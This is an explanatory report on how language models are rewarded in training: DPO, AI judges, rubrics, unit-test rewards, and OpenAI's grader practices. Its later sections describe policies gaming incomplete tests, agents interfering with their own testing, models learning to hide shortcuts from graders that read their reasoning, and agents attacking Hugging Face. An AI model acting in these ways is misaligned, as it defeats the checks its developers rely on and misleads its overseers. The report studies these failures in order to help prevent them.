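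Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d(a − b ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, also fitted these results when the researchers replaced the gold reward with GPT-4's win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the data are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow this formula. With 256 posts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 6 points. Still, the pattern is unlikely to be noise, because it recurred across losses and model sizes, and again with a Gemma model trained on Anthropic's dialogue data.

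Implicit rewards also showed problems familiar from ordinary reward models. After controlling for model size, the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons barely predicted the quality of the policy. Smaller models' implicit rewards depended more on response length. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't prevent the decline, and may have made it worse.

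### How a policy can exploit a reward that nobody queries

In ordinary RLHF, the policy can produce an unusual response that the reward model scores too highly, and PPO then makes such responses more common. This can't happen in DPO, because no model scores new responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline in performance under DPO to what its loss leaves undetermined.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contains only one comparison, in which A was judged better than B, leaving C unjudged. The table gives two policies and their implicit rewards for β = 0.1.

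| | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 81% | 9% | 10% | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Implicit reward | 0.06 | −0.16 | 0.00 | | |
| Policy 2 | 9% | 1% | 90% | 0.59 | 1.79 |
| Implicit reward | −0.16 | −0.38 | 0.22 | | |

Both policies make A nine times as probable as B, so they have the same loss, but Policy 2 writes the unjudged response 90% of the time. A KL penalty measured on the policy's own responses would count against Policy 2, but the DPO loss contains only the probabilities of A and B.

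Policy 2's implicit reward ranks C above the response that the labeler chose. This is an ordinary reward-model error, a wrong score for text that the comparisons don't cover. With PPO, the policy has to sample such a response before training can reinforce it. DPO uses one network as both reward model and policy, so an error in the implicit reward is already an error in the policy's probabilities, even if the response is never sampled during training.

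Whether training produces something like Policy 1 or Policy 2 depends on how the network generalises. The researchers tested this with a small network that made three choices in a row, each from three options, giving 27 possible sequences. They trained it on three demonstrations and one comparison. All three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences that appeared in neither the demonstrations nor the comparison, although the DPO results varied a lot from run to run. The setup deliberately exaggerates the scarcity of data, but real comparisons also cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses.

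When a language model is trained with DPO, the probability of the chosen response often falls along with that of the rejected one. Other responses must then become more probable, since probabilities add up to 1. This isn't always harmful. In the summary experiments, quality rose at first as the chosen responses became less probable, and fell only later. Training started from a reference model already fine-tuned on the chosen summaries, so the model had to move away from them to improve on them.

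Ryan Greenblatt had mentioned DPO in his exchange with Adam Gleave as a method without a separate reward model to exploit. These results suggest that training without a separate reward model still depends on good generalisation. The remedy is also the one Greenblatt proposed for RLHF, which is to collect comparisons of the current policy's responses and train again. This requires a person or an AI judge to make the comparisons.

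### AI judges in place of labelers

An AI judge can compare responses at any hour and for much less than a labeller's wage. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a language model labelled comparisons for harmlessness. Rafailov and colleagues describe the human supervision as a written text that told the model what to look for.

To produce a label, the judge reads a prompt, two responses and a principle, such as "choose the response that is less likely to help someone commit a crime". It answers A or B, and this answer (or the probability it gives to each letter) replaces a labeler's choice. The developer can train an ordinary reward model on these labels, use them for DPO, or skip the labels and have the judge score responses directly during reinforcement learning. If the developer trains a reward model, it approximates the judge, which itself approximates human judgment, and the policy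 can exploit errors in either approximation.

An AI judge can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other and still favour the wrong policy. In the DPO experiments, for example, both people and GPT-4 compared DPO's summaries with PPO's. GPT-4 did so with two prompts, one only about which summary better covered the important points and the other also about which was more concise.

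| | People | GPT-4, important points only | GPT-4, also concise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred DPO's summary | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| Agreed with a person's choice | 65% | 70% | 67% |

With the simpler prompt, GPT-4's choices matched those of individual people slightly more often, though the difference may be chance. Yet it favoured PPO overall, while people favoured DPO. It also chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Random disagreements largely cancel out over thousands of updates, but a consistent bias towards repetition would push the policy in the same direction every time, so changing a few words in the judge's prompt can change what the policy learns.

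AI judges can also accept text that people would immediately reject. Some have approved responses with no content. In the Adv-RM experiments, an AI judge missed most of the attacks that people recognised.

### Scoring with rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with a list of narrower questions. If a parent asks about a feverish child, the rubric might give an answer 3 points for saying when to see a doctor, 3 for warning against aspirin, 2 for asking the child's age and 2 for plain language. A judge marks each item, and the reward is the share of points earned. An answer that does everything except ask the age gets 0.8.

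This feedback covers every response the policy writes, and partial credit distinguishes between responses that pass-or-fail grading would score the same. Developers can also read and change the standard. If a policy starts to pad its answers, a developer can add a line about length the same day instead of collecting thousands of new comparisons.

But the rubric rewards only what its author thought of. An answer that satisfies all four items and also recommends ten times the safe dose of a medicine gets full marks. An optimised policy may also learn to mention each item in a way that satisfies the judge without helping the parent. In *Rubric Dropout*, the medical model's rubric score kept rising while its score on an independent benchmark fell.

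*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) concentrates on a different weakness, which is that the judge may not apply the rubric correctly. Moderately sized language models often struggle with complicated instructions and with filling in many fields at once. The method therefore trains the judge before using it to train a policy:

1. Several leading language models score sample responses against the rubric, each working independently.
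2. For each criterion, the median of their scores becomes the target. If three models give 0, 1 and 1, the target is 1.
3. The judge practises by reinforcement learning. It gets one reward for filling in the form correctly and another for matching the targets.

Each criterion is either "verifiable" or "fuzzy". For a verifiable criterion, the judge extracts a specific value from the response, and training checks that value. For a fuzzy criterion, training checks the credit the judge gave. Training does not reward or penalise the judge's written reasoning.

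Like an ensemble, the median protects against one model's odd mistake but not against errors that most of the models share. If most of them overrate confident answers, the target will be too high for those answers. The judge's training reward is checkable only in that a program can compare the judge's output with the other models' consensus, which may be wrong. The robustness problem therefore remains, though it may be smaller if narrow questions are easier to judge than overall quality.

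### Answers that a program can check

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can compare the policy's final answer with it. For a programming task, the program can run the policy's code on unit tests, which supply inputs and check the outputs. The reward is typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Checking answers with a program needs no learned evaluator because the developer can state exactly what counts as correct. If the answer is 42, a persuasive argument for 41 gets no reward. Paraphrasing and flattery don't affect the reward either, as long as the program can find the answer. A crude checker may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", but a programmer can find and fix that error more directly than a preference spread over billions of parameters. Wen and colleagues' results with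 actual correctness as the reward also support this approach.

Every response gets a score with little effort, so feedback is dense across responses. It is sparse within each response, because a 5,000-token solution that goes wrong in its last line gets the same 0 as one that never made sense.

The feedback can also be sparse across responses. GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so the policy learns nothing from a group whose answers are all wrong or all right. The chance that a group of 16 independent attempts includes both right and wrong answers depends on how often the policy succeeds.

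| Policy's success rate on the problem | Chance that a group of 16 is informative |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 15% |

Training therefore works best on problems of moderate difficulty, and a policy can fail to improve on those it almost never solves. Process reward models can help by scoring intermediate steps, but they are learned evaluators and make their own errors.

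The bigger limitation is that most requests have no answer to check. InstructGPT's customers, for example, mostly wanted new pieces of writing or ideas. Developers still have to compare such writing case by case. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese company's language model, compares the model's Chinese-language reports with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro in 527 cases. One model won 350 times and the other 162, with 15 ties. This was an evaluation, but a training signal for the same task would face the same difficulty, because no unit test can be written to show which of two reports is better.

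Even in mathematics, checking the final answer doesn't cover everything people want. A solution can reach the right number through two mistakes that cancel out, or through reasoning that no student could follow.

### What happens when the tests are incomplete

A set of unit tests is also a proxy. If the only test of a sorting function gives it the list 3, 1, 2, a program that always returns 1, 2, 3 passes. Wen and colleagues' reward for passing two easy tests had the same weakness.

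Every program that passes gets a reward of 1, so the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference policy's probability of each by the same factor, e^(1/β), before rescaling. The proportion of real solutions among passing programs therefore stays the same as in the reference policy, which suggests that this failure will be worst when that proportion is low. The table illustrates this with invented figures for an easy and a hard problem.

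| | Real solutions, before training | Shortcuts that pass the tests, before training | Real solutions among passing programs, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy problem | 30% | 1% | 97% |
| Hard problem | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

On the hard problem, a fully trained policy would take the shortcut about ten times out of eleven. The reward would be high in both cases. Real training covers many problems at once, so a policy rewarded for taking shortcuts on hard problems might also take them on problems it could have solved properly.

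Adding tests helps more reliably than adding comparisons, because a test that catches a shortcut catches it every time. But tests can only cover cases that someone anticipated. When the policy is an agent that can run commands and edit files, it may also be able to interfere with the testing. A developer can have an AI judge check the agent's work for cheating, but the reward then depends again on a learned evaluator, which the tests were supposed to make unnecessary.

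### What developers say they train on

OpenAI's public statements show that graders of this kind remain in use. Since describing its mix of reward signals after the GPT-4o update of 2025, the company has disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* explains that the graders are language models that read transcripts and produce scores, and that those scores inform the reward. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning.)

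The accident matters because developers read this reasoning to find out whether a model is cheating. If a grader gives a lower score when the reasoning mentions a shortcut, the policy may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it. OpenAI argued that its mistake had not made the reasoning harder to monitor, and the Redwood reviewer, an outside researcher, mostly agreed with its analysis.

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning under the title *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), the company wants developers to use AI agents and people to clean up training datasets, and to tune graders to penalise models that try to exploit their test environments, so that training does not reward exploits. It also wants automated graders not to see a model's step-by-step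 reasoning. OpenAI presented the measures as a way to prevent incidents like its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The outline quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026) lists "grader tuning" alongside dataset reviews and analysis of earlier training runs.

These documents show that language-model graders contribute to the reward in some of OpenAI's recent training, and that the company considers tuning them a safety measure. They don't show how much of the reward comes from graders rather than exact checks, or whether a reward model trained on human comparisons still plays a part. OpenAI presumably doesn't think exact checks are enough, since a perfect check would never reward an exploit and graders would have nothing to penalise. Its advice to hide the policy's reasoning from graders also implies that it expects the policy to adapt to whatever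 they can see. These inferences may not hold for other companies.

The guidelines also address errors that could pass from one model to the next. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model so that they can undo the effects of its output. The site's own examples of such uses are generating data and grading. If a model that favours flattery graded its successor, it could reward the same flattery, and the developer would need records of the grader's use to find out which models it had helped to train.
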